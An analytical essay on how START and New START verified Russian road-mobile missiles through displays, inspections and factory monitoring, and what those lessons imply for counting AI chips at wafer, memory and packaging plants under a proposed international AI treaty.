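A display therefore gave an attacker little lasting help. For a few hours, it showed the locations of at most a tenth of the road-mobile launchers, at shelters whose positions the other side already knew. The host could move those launchers as soon as the display ended, and the rest of the force could stay hidden throughout.

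The launchers were safe only if they used the space they were allowed, since one or two warheads could destroy a whole restricted area. armscontrol.ru's *The Future of Russian-US Strategic Arms Reductions*, a summary of a meeting of specialists, records the view that Russia's road-mobile missiles might survive an attack if they dispersed properly and if nuclear forces were too small to blanket the areas where they operated. Neither condition held at the time of the meeting. The treaty allowed Russia to hide its missiles, but Russia still had to pay for the fuel, crews and maintenance to keep them moving.

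### How many SS-25 launchers a display could show

In the treaty's database for September 1990, the Soviet Union declared 288 deployed SS-25 launchers. Ten percent is 28.8, so one request could cover at most 28. But the United States had to choose whole restricted areas. If each area held nine launchers, the usual number in an SS-25 regiment, the force would occupy 32 areas, and one request could cover three of them, with 27 launchers.

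| Requests used for SS-25s in a year | Most launchers displayed | Share of the 288 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 9% |
| 4 | 108 | 38% |
| 7 | 189 | 66% |

These figures are maximums because they assume that the United States never chose the same area twice and that every launcher was in its area. Using all seven requests on SS-25s would have left none for trains or bombers.

The United States could not add up the launchers displayed on different dates, because a launcher displayed at one base in March might be at another in June. It could have avoided this problem by making several requests at once, which Article XII did not forbid. Seven requests on the same day, spread over at least four bases, could have shown 189 launchers at the same time. The United States would then have had to wait until the next treaty year to make another ordinary request.

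The ten percent limit would have worked badly for a small force. If a country had fewer than 90 launchers, based in areas of nine, a single area would have held more than ten percent of them, and the other side could not have requested any display.

### What a surplus or a shortfall would mean

Suppose the database lists nine launchers at a restricted area and a satellite photographs ten during a display. The extra launcher could be legal if it had just moved there from another declared facility, but the owner should have announced the move at least 24 hours before it began. Without that notice, the launcher is either undeclared or in the wrong place, and the owner has broken the treaty. An eleventh launcher would be a violation even with notice, because no restricted area could hold more than ten. The owner could not easily pass off an extra launcher as a training vehicle, since START required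 mobile training launchers to look different from real ones in satellite pictures.

A shortfall would prove much less. If a satellite picture showed only six of the nine launchers, the other three might have been on routine movements, which the owner did not have to report. The owner had to display only the launchers then in the restricted area and did not have to call the others back. Even an empty restricted area could have been legal. But if the same launchers were missing from many pictures over several months, the other side could reasonably ask where they were based.

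The rule about absent launchers also gave a cheating country a way to hide extra ones. Soon after inspectors named a site for an ordinary inspection, the host had to stop large vehicles from leaving it. Article XII had no such rule for displays, so the host had up to 12 hours to send an extra launcher into the deployment area. Concealment was legal there, and anyone who saw the launcher might have taken it for a permitted one on a routine movement.

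Even so, the owner would have had to move an extra launcher out every time the other side requested a display at that base. A satellite might have photographed the launcher leaving, and the launcher would have needed a hiding place for most of a day. Displays therefore made it riskier to keep extra launchers at a declared base, but were unlikely to catch a cheat who had prepared for them.

Analysts also could not identify a particular missile from a satellite picture, because the serial number on its canister was too small to read from orbit. They could not see whether a canister held a missile or how many warheads the missile carried, either. An empty canister did not affect the count of deployed missiles, because START counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile. A dummy launcher could have replaced a missing one in the picture, but this would not have lowered the official count.

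Inspectors could answer some of these questions on the ground. A display and an inspection could not take place at the same facility at the same time, but one could follow the other. If a display showed nine launchers, for example, inspectors could then visit the base and compare the missiles' serial numbers with the records. Neither measure would have revealed launchers at a base the owner had never declared.

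### The earlier rule in the INF treaty

START's negotiators had a model for these displays in the 1987 INF treaty. That treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so the United States had reason to check that no SS-20s were hidden at SS-25 bases. The treaty's text (Reagan Library, 1987) allowed requests for displays at SS-25 bases, except those the Soviet Union had converted from SS-20 bases.

| | INF treaty | START |
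|---|---|---|
| Requests | Six a year | Seven a year, shared with trains and bombers |
| Road-mobile launchers covered by one request | All those at one base | Those in chosen areas of one base, up to ten percent of the force |
| Latest start | 6 hours after the request | 12 hours after the request |
| End | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Position of launchers | Completely out of their shelters | Beside their shelters or halfway out |
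| How long the right lasted | Three years at most | As long as the treaty |

The INF rule was stricter than START's in most respects. The host had half as long to prepare, and had to display the whole base and bring the launchers fully out of their shelters. A launcher halfway out of its shelter is still easy to count, so relaxing that requirement probably did little to weaken verification. START's longer preparation time mattered more, because it gave the host six more hours to move an extra launcher away.

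The United States' right under the INF Treaty to request displays of SS-25s ended by 1 June 1991, three years after that treaty took effect. START did not take effect until December 1994, so for three and a half years the United States had no such right under either treaty.

There is little public evidence of how often either side used its START right to request displays of road-mobile launchers. The treaty's publicity rules classed these requests as information that the two governments would not normally release. The yearly limit of seven gives only the maximum number of displays.

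New START did not include displays. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), a hostile assessment written while the Senate was considering the treaty, objected to this and to the loss of START's limits on bases and deployment areas. It argued that secret bases would be much harder to spot by satellite without declared deployment areas. The Obama administration answered that data exchanges, exhibitions, inspections and satellites would be enough to verify mobile missiles. Losing the deployment areas was probably more serious than losing the displays, because displays covered only declared bases, while the areas' boundaries made any launcher outside them suspicious.

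## What the system could miss, and how it performed

A government that wanted more mobile missiles than START allowed could have hidden missiles built before the count began, assembled new ones in a secret plant, or mixed extra ones in with the legal ones at declared bases. Different measures hindered each plan, and the government would also have needed launchers, crews and maintenance sites for the extra missiles.

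### Missiles hidden before the count began

Hiding old missiles was the easiest way to start cheating, because the owner only had to leave them out of its first declaration. The United States would then have had to find them with satellites, intercepted signals and informants.

Robert Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence when the Senate considered START, conceded that some undeclared missiles might be at sites his analysts had not identified. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Gates judged only that there had been no large programme to store "several hundred or more" strategic missiles. That judgment did not rule out a hidden stock of 100 missiles, which would have been substantial compared with the 288 deployed SS-25 launchers the Soviet Union had declared.

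American intelligence had recently missed some smaller missiles. In 1990, at least two years after signing the INF treaty, which banned SS-23 missiles, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had given some to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) explains that the transfer broke no rule, because it came before signature and the three countries were not parties. Even so, the case showed that a declared stock could be incomplete for years without anyone noticing.

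Later evidence was more reassuring. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) reports that some American estimates of Soviet weapons production turned out to be too high once inspectors visited Russian bases. If analysts had overestimated production, a gap between their figures and the Soviet declaration was weaker evidence of hidden missiles.

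A country that hid missiles but not launchers could have used the missiles only as reloads or on the spare launchers that START allowed. If it hid launchers too, it would have needed somewhere for crews to practise and technicians to maintain the missiles. It would not have needed secret flight tests, because it could openly test legal missiles of the same type.

### A secret assembly plant

A secret plant could have kept adding missiles after the count began. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the possibility of covert production and deployment "particularly worrisome", partly because of a right that American negotiators had given up.

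The United States had wanted to station resident monitors at the factories that made solid rocket motors and to account for every motor. An SS-25 needs three motors, one for each stage. If monitors had counted every motor, a secret assembly plant would have needed a secret motor factory to supply it. The Soviet side resisted, and the United States dropped the demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, acknowledged to the committee that the final treaty gave less confidence that nobody was making or assembling extra missiles at undeclared facilities.

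A cheat could therefore have tried to divert motors from a legal factory. START's rule on nozzles made this harder, and the secret plant would also have needed canisters, guidance equipment and launchers. START put no resident monitors at launcher factories, so a few extra launchers might have been easier to obtain than the missiles. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 also made cheating harder, because supply lines between the former republics now crossed international borders.

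Suspect-site inspections were START's most direct check for secret assembly. According to treaty text quoted by the Heritage Foundation, their purpose was to confirm that "covert assembly" of mobile missiles or their first stages was not occurring. Inspectors could visit sites that were not declared missile plants but might be able to assemble these missiles or stages.

The right to inspect suspect sites was narrow. The treaty named three such sites for each side, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), and Ukraine's Pavlograd plant became one in 1995. Visits also counted against the yearly quota of 15 ordinary inspections. Making the maximum of two visits to each of the three original sites would have left the United States nine inspections that year for about 70 declared facilities in the former Soviet Union.

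The larger problem was that both sides knew which sites were on the list. Inspections could discourage a government from using those sites, which were presumably the most convenient, but it could have built a secret plant elsewhere. Under START, either side could ask for a "special access visit" to other places. According to a US Army briefing (2010), such a visit could potentially reach facilities missing from the treaty's lists, and eligible government and contractor sites had to prepare contingency plans. But the side asking for a visit first had to have a particular place in mind, so the search for an unknown plant still began with intelligence.

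### Extra missiles at declared bases

START was best equipped to catch extra missiles at declared bases, where inspections, serial numbers and displays to satellites all applied.

The obvious way to evade these checks was to keep the extra launchers in the field whenever inspectors came. In 2010, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought this would be impractical to do permanently. Launchers need regular maintenance, and every unit must take its turn training, including those with legal launchers. After a few inspections of a base, analysts would also have a record of which missiles were usually there and could ask about any that never were.

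The Heritage Foundation argued that Russia could hide secret mobile launchers in facilities quite unlike their normal bases, because it had already kept declared ones in such places. Under START, Russia had kept some SS-25 launchers in facilities of this kind, outside their restricted areas, for long periods.

This is good evidence against the claim that a mobile missile cannot operate without its usual base. It is weaker evidence that a secret force could stay hidden, because the United States knew where those launchers were and complained about them. A hidden unit would have needed the same fuel, guards and repairs without attracting attention.

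### Disputes over launchers and canisters

Russia and the other successor states met START's main limits. By the December 2001 deadline, they had 1,136 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 1,600, and 5,518 warheads against a limit of 6,000, according to the US State Department. The department's 2005 report nevertheless describes several disputes, three of them directly about mobile missiles.

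- **New launchers.** Russia moved some road-mobile launchers to a "break-in" area more than 60 miles from the factory without declaring that they had left. Under START, a launcher entered the count when it first left the plant, and its owner had five days to report this. The report found that Russia "continues to violate" these rules.
- **Launchers outside restricted areas.** At two bases, Russia kept deployed SS-25 launchers elsewhere while it built their restricted areas. Inspectors could not carry out some of their inspections until the two governments agreed on an interim arrangement. Russia later moved the launchers away, and the United States closed the issue, though it still judged that the practice had violated the treaty.
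- **Canister measurements.** Russia stopped inspectors from measuring the canisters of SS-24s on railcars. Similar problems arose with the SS-25 and its successor, the SS-27, on road launchers. The two sides agreed on a solution for the road-mobile types, but by 2005 they had not put it into practice for the SS-27.

The first dispute mattered most for the count, because for a time the other side's records did not include some launchers. No American monitors watched the launcher factory, so the United States must have learned of the practice in some other way. The canister dispute made it harder to confirm a missile's type, but inspectors could still see that a canister was there.

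The two sides also argued about covers that hid too much of a missile's front section for inspectors to count the warheads. Here Russia did make some effort to satisfy the Americans. It let them use radiation detectors to check that extra objects were not nuclear, and in February 2006 it held a three-day demonstration for them at an SS-25 base, recorded in the US Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007).

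The treaty's members discussed such problems in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which produced 55 agreements, 40 joint statements and 29 changes to the diagrams of sites open to inspection over 15 years. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that the members were arguing about locations and procedures, not about how many missiles each side had. It thought most breaches were probably meant to save money. The SS-25s at the two unfinished bases fit that explanation, because following the rules would have meant building the restricted areas sooner or moving the launchers.

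Russia also complained about American compliance. The Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged* describes Russian objections to American limits on inspections of the Trident II submarine missile and to how the United States destroyed MX (Peacekeeper) missiles. In August 2010 the Russian Foreign Ministry published a longer list of complaints. The ministry objected that the United States had converted five missile silos in California for missile defence interceptors and had not shown that converted B-1 bombers could never carry nuclear weapons again. The Hindu adds that Washington had withheld flight data from some Trident II tests on the grounds that the missiles were British. The State Department replied that the United States had met its obligations.

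None of these complaints concerned American mobile missiles, because the United States had none in service. This may also help explain why most disputes about START's mobile missile rules were over Russian conduct.

### What a clean record could prove

In July 2010 the State Department reported that Russia had been "in compliance" with START's central limits for all 15 years. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) describes differing reactions to the report in Washington. Senator John McCain pointed to the issues still unresolved when START expired. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official who had led the New START negotiations, called them minor technical matters and said there was "no history of cheating on the central obligations".

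Gottemoeller also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. That is hard to reconcile with the 2005 report, which used the word "violate" about Russia's new launchers. The narrower claim about central obligations is easier to defend. Christopher Ford, a critic of the Obama administration's arms control policy, called the American report flawed and the Russian one "quite a rambling mess" in *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis* (2010).

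The finding on central limits also applied only to deployed weapons. Spare mobile missiles fell under a separate cap of 250, and American intelligence had found them the hardest to count. A government could have kept 30 undeclared missiles in storage for 15 years and stayed within every central limit.

A clean record is more reassuring the more likely the measures were to expose a violation. Suppose that in 1994 analysts had put the chance of a hidden Russian stock at 20 percent.

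| Chance that START would have exposed the stock by 2009 | Chance of a hidden stock after 15 years with no discovery |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

The first row might describe many extra missiles in regular use at declared bases. The last might describe a few in an undeclared shed, where inspectors had no right to look. Fifteen uneventful years would hardly have changed the estimate for the missiles in the shed. In 2010, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted that it had been difficult under START to know for certain how many spare mobile missiles Russia had, and that it would remain so.

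American confidence rested on politics as well as monitoring. In 1992 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that the same gaps would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. It also took the Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning that the Russian military might violate START against the wishes of civilian leaders.

### New START's lighter system

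The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) records that the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. New START set lower limits of 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It counted mobile missiles within these totals, without a separate limit, and removed many of the measures designed for them.

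| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| New missiles leaving the plant | Resident monitors at the gate | At least 48 hours' notice, with serial numbers |
| Spare mobile missiles | No more than 250 | No limit |
| Displays of road-mobile launchers | On request | None |
| Inspections after exercises | Yes | None |
| Suspect-site inspections and special access visits | Yes | None |
| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
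| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year |

The two sides still had to display converted or eliminated weapons to satellites, but this did not help anyone count the launchers in service.

The 48-hour notice partly replaced the monitors at Votkinsk, whose post had closed in 2009. When Russia announced that a missile was about to leave, American analysts could point a satellite at the plant and check the notice against what they saw. They had no such cue for a missile that Russia did not announce, whereas resident monitors would have measured the railcar carrying it with or without a notice.

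According to the Congressional Research Service, critics worried mainly that the United States no longer had an independent count of new missiles, and that without notices or inspections after exercises, Russia might bring extra missiles into a deployment area along with the returning force. The Heritage Foundation added that lower limits made each hidden missile more valuable. Fifty extra warheads would be less than 1 percent of the 6,000 that START allowed, but more than 3 percent of New START's 1,550.

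Heritage also cited the SS-16, an earlier mobile missile that the Reagan administration believed the Soviet Union had secretly deployed. American satellites and other sensors could not settle whether it had. Critics saw this as an example of what monitoring mobile missiles would be like without START's special measures.

Defenders replied that the danger START was designed to address had largely passed. Brooks, START's negotiator, said monitors had gone to Votkinsk because of fears about large numbers of spare missiles and launchers, but that this had "proven not to be a genuine worry". *New START and Verification* (2011), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes him and notes that the Bush administration had already left resident monitoring out of its own 2008 proposal.

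Production had also fallen far below its 1980s level. The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2011 Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year to its force. If a plant makes 40 missiles a year and secretly diverts one in ten, it has 40 hidden missiles after a decade. If it makes seven a year and diverts the same share, it has seven. Each shipment is also easier to notice when there are few.

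This was probably the defenders' best argument, but it depended on Russian budgets, which could change. In the mid-2000s Russia's defence minister had announced plans to buy 17 ICBMs in one year, about three times the previous rate, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reports on Nuclear Treaty Implementation*. The plan included silo missiles as well as mobile ones.

Although New START allowed fewer inspections overall, it let inspectors check Russia's declarations more thoroughly than START had. START allowed 15 inspections a year to check declared numbers at about 70 facilities, so inspectors could reach roughly one in five. New START allowed 18 a year at 35 Russian facilities, or about one in two, and ten of these visits could also check how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors were still no better able to find a facility that Russia had left out of its declarations.

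Gates, by now Secretary of Defense, instead wrote to the Senate that he and the military chiefs judged that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by cheating. Extra Russian warheads would not threaten American submarines at sea, and the United States could quickly load more warheads onto its own missiles and bombers. Their judgment was partly about verification, but mostly about how little undetected cheating would matter. A country without similar forces in reserve could not have relied on this argument.

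START had already expired when the Senate considered New START in 2010, and neither government had proposed extending it. Rejecting the new treaty would in practice have meant having no inspections.

### From suspension to expiry

New START began well. In its first 11 months the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, Russia carried out 17 in the United States, and the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notices.

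Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* summarises a later State Department report, which found that Russia was refusing inspections and no longer sending regular data updates. Russia said it was still keeping to the warhead limit, but the United States had lost much of its ability to check.

The treaty had a ten-year term, which the two governments extended once. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, ending its limits, serial number lists, inspection rights, and ban on interfering with the other side's satellites or concealing weapons from them.

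Each country still has its satellites, radars and other sensors. The obligation to announce missile tests did not end when New START expired, because it comes from a separate 1988 agreement. American analysts also have the records from START, but these cover less of Russia's force as it retires the SS-25 and deploys newer missiles.

Any new limit on mobile missiles would have to start with another declaration of existing stocks. The United States knows far more about Russia's older missiles than it did in 1994. But it has no count from monitors at the factory gate of missiles built since December 2009, and it has also had no inspections of those built since the suspension.

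## Counting AI chips where they are made

Every new Soviet mobile missile left one of two final assembly plants, so START could station monitors at their gates. AI chips have no equivalent plant, since firms in several countries make the parts. The object to count also changes during production, from a pattern on a silicon wafer to a sealed package and then to one component of a server. A government that wanted to monitor chip production this way would first have to choose the stage at which to count them.

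### Four possible gates

The main steps in making AI hardware are wafer fabrication, production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacks of fast memory chips), advanced packaging (joining the memory to the processor) and server assembly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) names many of the firms involved. The paper contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would ban large AI training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much of each step's output went into the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in 2025.

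| Step | Main firms | Share used for these AI chips, 2025 | Object to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced processors | About 10% | 12-inch discs, each holding dozens of AI processors |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 90% by value | Stacks about 11 millimetres square |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 87% | Finished chips |
| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | – | Servers and racks |

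Wafers are easy to count and come from few places. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support it. But about 90 percent of advanced wafers become processors for phones, computers and other products. Apple alone probably used more three-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together.

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's plants completed about 3.8 million three- and five-nanometre wafers that year. If plants secretly switched one percent of those wafers to AI processors, and each wafer yielded 20 finished chips, they would produce 760,000 extra AI chips. The number of wafers would stay the same, so inspectors would also have to know what was on each one.

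Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so missing HBM is a clearer warning than a missing wafer. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch could not attribute about $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36 percent of world supply, to the four American designers. The unexplained amount fell to about $940 million, or 15 percent, the next quarter. Epoch links the drop to reports that Chinese firms stockpiled memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese companies that month. At four stacks each, that would be enough for about 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips.

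These purchases took place before the controls, but they show what analysts can learn by comparing supply with known use. Analysts could tell from public figures that a large amount of memory had gone elsewhere, but not which warehouses it was in. The 36 percent was also a weaker signal than it appears, because the unexplained share had been above 30 percent all year.

Packaging plants are probably the best place for a monitored gate. TSMC's CoWoS process is the standard for high-end AI chips, and few other products share its lines. By the end of 2025 TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, and industry estimates for the end of 2026 are 90,000 to 110,000. Monitors at the exit could count complete AI chips. A cheat could avoid them by sending unpackaged processors to a hidden packaging line, so monitors would also need a record of each batch's route from the wafer plant.

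By the time chips reach the server makers, they have spread among many more firms. A server is easier to count than a loose chip, but a count of servers would miss any chip that disappeared earlier. Server makers' records would therefore be more useful for checking the packaging plants' shipments than as the main count.

### What monitors would do

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an early plan for counting chips at the plant. Baker uses the plan to show that methods from nuclear agreements could work for chips, not to recommend a policy. Governments would declare to an international organisation their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the organisation would then look for secret production.

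| How a country might make chips secretly | Baker's main checks |
|---|---|
| Report too few chips from a known plant | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of materials bought, monitors at the exits |
| Hide extra machines in a known plant | Inspections for undeclared machines and secret rooms, records of machines bought, monitors at exits and entrances |
| Build a secret plant | Satellites, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites |

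START's procedures covered only what left a missile plant, but Baker's monitors would also watch what enters a chip plant. This makes sense because chipmaking machines are rarer than chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced processors. A country that wanted a secret plant would have to obtain some of these machines without ASML's records showing it, or make chips without them.

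Baker counts at least five layers of defence, including checks at data centres, against a serious attempt to possess and use many undeclared chips. The number of layers is only a rough guide to the system's strength, because it doesn't show how likely each layer is to detect cheating. Some layers could also fail together, since a host that could falsify a plant's production records might be able to falsify its purchasing records too.

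In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors check a plant's capacity, audit its inventory, interview employees and install cameras. Companies along the supply chain would register their production sites and keep a chain of custody, a record of every transfer and period in storage. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and a chip is hard to find once it has gone missing.

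Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up inspections and continuous monitoring at the plants in less than a year. They estimate that tracking raw materials and components would take one to three years to set up, and they doubt that all the materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. These estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of them. The slow installation of equipment at Votkinsk suggests that their estimate for the plants is optimistic.

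The draft treaty would require monitoring from the plant that makes the processor or the memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chip was in a declared data centre. If monitors could not cover a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips. A council led by the United States and China could also limit annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips to use after leaving the treaty. START's cap on spare mobile missiles had a similar purpose.

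The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling the equipment would need the whole council's agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a plant can produce chips for many. Their main worry is a country that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry and then withdraws.

Scher and colleagues use START as a precedent for several parts of their system: declaring locations, conducting many on-site inspections, and keeping missiles away from space-launch sites so that the two were easier to tell apart. But they cite the INF treaty for monitoring at the factory gate. START would have been a closer match because, like the draft treaty, it let production continue and required a count. They write that past agreements show such measures are politically and practically possible,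 but they don't claim that these precedents show the measures would work for AI.

### From measuring to bookkeeping

START's monitors could ignore any load much smaller than a missile. A packaged AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so monitors at a chip plant would have to worry about the personnel exits too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside, but say that AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. An expert would have to open the package to see these features, so a monitor could not check for them in a sealed carton.

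Monitors would therefore have to compare what went into a plant with what came out, an approach called a mass balance. The small pieces of silicon that workers cut from a wafer are called dies, and the share that pass their tests is the yield. Epoch uses a formula to work out how many wafers a given number of chips requires. Monitors could turn it round:

**finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip**

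Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and 70 percent of the dies work. That gives 42,000 good dies. If each chip needs two, the packaging plant can assemble 21,000 chips. If 97 percent of those work, it ships 20,370.

If the wafer plant reported a die yield of 69 percent when the true figure was 70, it could hide 600 good dies, enough for about 290 finished chips, or 1.4 percent of the output. A false report this small would be hard to detect from outside. Epoch AI puts typical die yields for advanced chips between 50 and 85 percent, depending partly on the size of the die.

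Inspectors could catch the false yield by counting the scrap. The plant in the example has reported 18,600 failed dies but has only 18,000. Inspectors would also need to test a sample of the scrap, because a cheat could put working dies in the scrap bin and collect them later. Some dies that fail the test for an expensive product would still work in a weaker one.

Like START's rule on canisters, the draft treaty puts the burden of proof on the owner. It counts defective chips as working chips until inspectors have overseen their destruction, which would give the manufacturer a reason to present its scrap promptly.

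Memory deliveries provide a second check because they limit how many chips a plant can finish. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, and the older H200 carries 141. In the example, the 600 hidden dies would be of little use without memory for 300 more chips. A cheat would have to get that memory from another company, which keeps its own records.

Timing also causes errors. Epoch assumes that about ten weeks pass between finishing a wafer and selling the finished chip, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Many chips are therefore partly finished at any moment, and two companies may record the same batch in different months. Inspectors would need every firm to count its stock on the same date.

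Sales figures would be a poor substitute for a count at the plant. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company had an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 that it could not sell. Reuters reported that it also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year. Monitors at the packaging plants would already have counted all of these chips, but sales figures at the time did not include them.

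### One percent of a year's output

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add up to about 7.7 million AI chips in the first nine months of 2025, or about ten million a year. At that rate, a one percent error in a year's count would leave about 100,000 chips unaccounted for.

The 100,000 missing chips would make a very large training cluster. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, so the missing chips would be enough for one to ten. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By its authors' estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 would reach it in under three hours and could complete a run 100 times larger in about 12 days.

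Monitors would also have to record each chip's model, because some models are much more powerful than others. Analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. By this measure, 100,000 missing B300s would be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, while 100,000 missing H20s would be equivalent to only 15,000.

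Outside estimates have errors much larger than one percent. Epoch gives most of its individual figures an uncertainty range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. One of its datasets lists 1,425,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for the first nine months of 2025, while another lists 750,000. The difference of 675,000 is almost seven times the error in the example. Analysts with access to the companies' books should be able to make far more accurate estimates.

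A plant that made 40 missiles a year produced about one every nine days, so 30 monitors had time to measure each railcar and read each serial number. The chip industry produces 40 AI chips about every two minutes. START's monitors could aim for an exact count, which they needed because even one missing missile mattered. Chip monitors would have to decide how much error to accept.

Nuclear energy inspections may therefore be a better model for this part of the task. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check how much nuclear material a plant holds, including powder, pellets and scrap. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", an amount that would matter for weapons, rather than to account for every gram. Baker notes that some states diverted much smaller amounts from inspected facilities.

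A chip agreement would need a similar threshold. If 10,000 missing chips were enough to matter, the annual count would have to be accurate to about 0.1 percent. Counting finished chips one by one might achieve that, but calculating their number from wafers and reported yields almost certainly would not.

Stocktaking could also be expensive. A full inventory of a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and the plant usually has to shut down. Baker estimates that chip inspections would cost the world economy roughly as much as nuclear inspections do, assuming that monitors can check a chip plant's output without interrupting production. Baker accepts that costs could be much higher if inspections disrupted production.

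### Chips already sold

Monitors at the plants could not count chips that had already left, just as monitors at Votkinsk could not count missiles built before they arrived. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power already sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published in January 2026, adds that these chips needed over ten gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The total has grown quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google.

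The total number of AI chips is better known than who holds them. Epoch AI (2026) assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, but attributes all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It also does not subtract chips their owners have retired.

Under the draft treaty, governments would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server makers, and foreign inspectors could check samples. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through channels that left a record. These records are a better starting point than American analysts had for Soviet missiles. But a sales record identifies the first buyer, who may have resold the chips.

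One reply is that production is growing so fast that the old stock will soon hardly matter. If a country hid one million H100-equivalents when the world had 15 million, they would make up almost 7 percent of the total, but less than 1 percent once the world had 150 million. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share. This seems right for a treaty that limits training, since a million hidden chips could still be used for a banned run however many others exist.

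Age reduces the problem, though less reliably than it did for missiles. Like missiles, AI chips wear out, generally after several years, but until then better software makes each one more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 90,000 chips could do after two years what would have taken 810,000 chips at the start.

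### Plants in third countries

The Soviet Union owned the missiles that START limited and the plants that made them. An agreement between the United States and China would cover many chips made in Taiwan, which would probably not be a member itself. SK Hynix and Samsung, which make much of the HBM, are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch.

Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting Taiwan's chip plants under an arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles. International inspectors work there under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan could make a similar commitment on chips.

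The nuclear arrangement shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone settling its political status. But those inspectors represent an international agency, and under the draft treaty the United States and China would also make their own checks. Taiwan would find it much harder to admit a Chinese government team to TSMC's plants. An international team would be more acceptable, but China would then have to trust its findings.

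Making chips in a third country also helps verification. The monitors at Votkinsk worked under escort from the country they were checking. TSMC would be making chips for customers in the countries under the limit, so it would have less to gain from hiding them. China might still suspect Taiwan of favouring the United States, because Taiwan needs American support.

### Trade secrets

START's monitors stayed outside the fence and learned little about how the plant worked. Chip monitors could not count accurately from outside, because a mass balance depends on the plant's yield. Chipmakers do not usually publish yields, which competitors could use to estimate a plant's costs.

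Monitoring the packaging plants would expose less than monitoring the wafer plants, since monitors could count finished chips without seeing how TSMC makes the processors. They could still work out the packaging yield if they counted both the finished chips and the failures.

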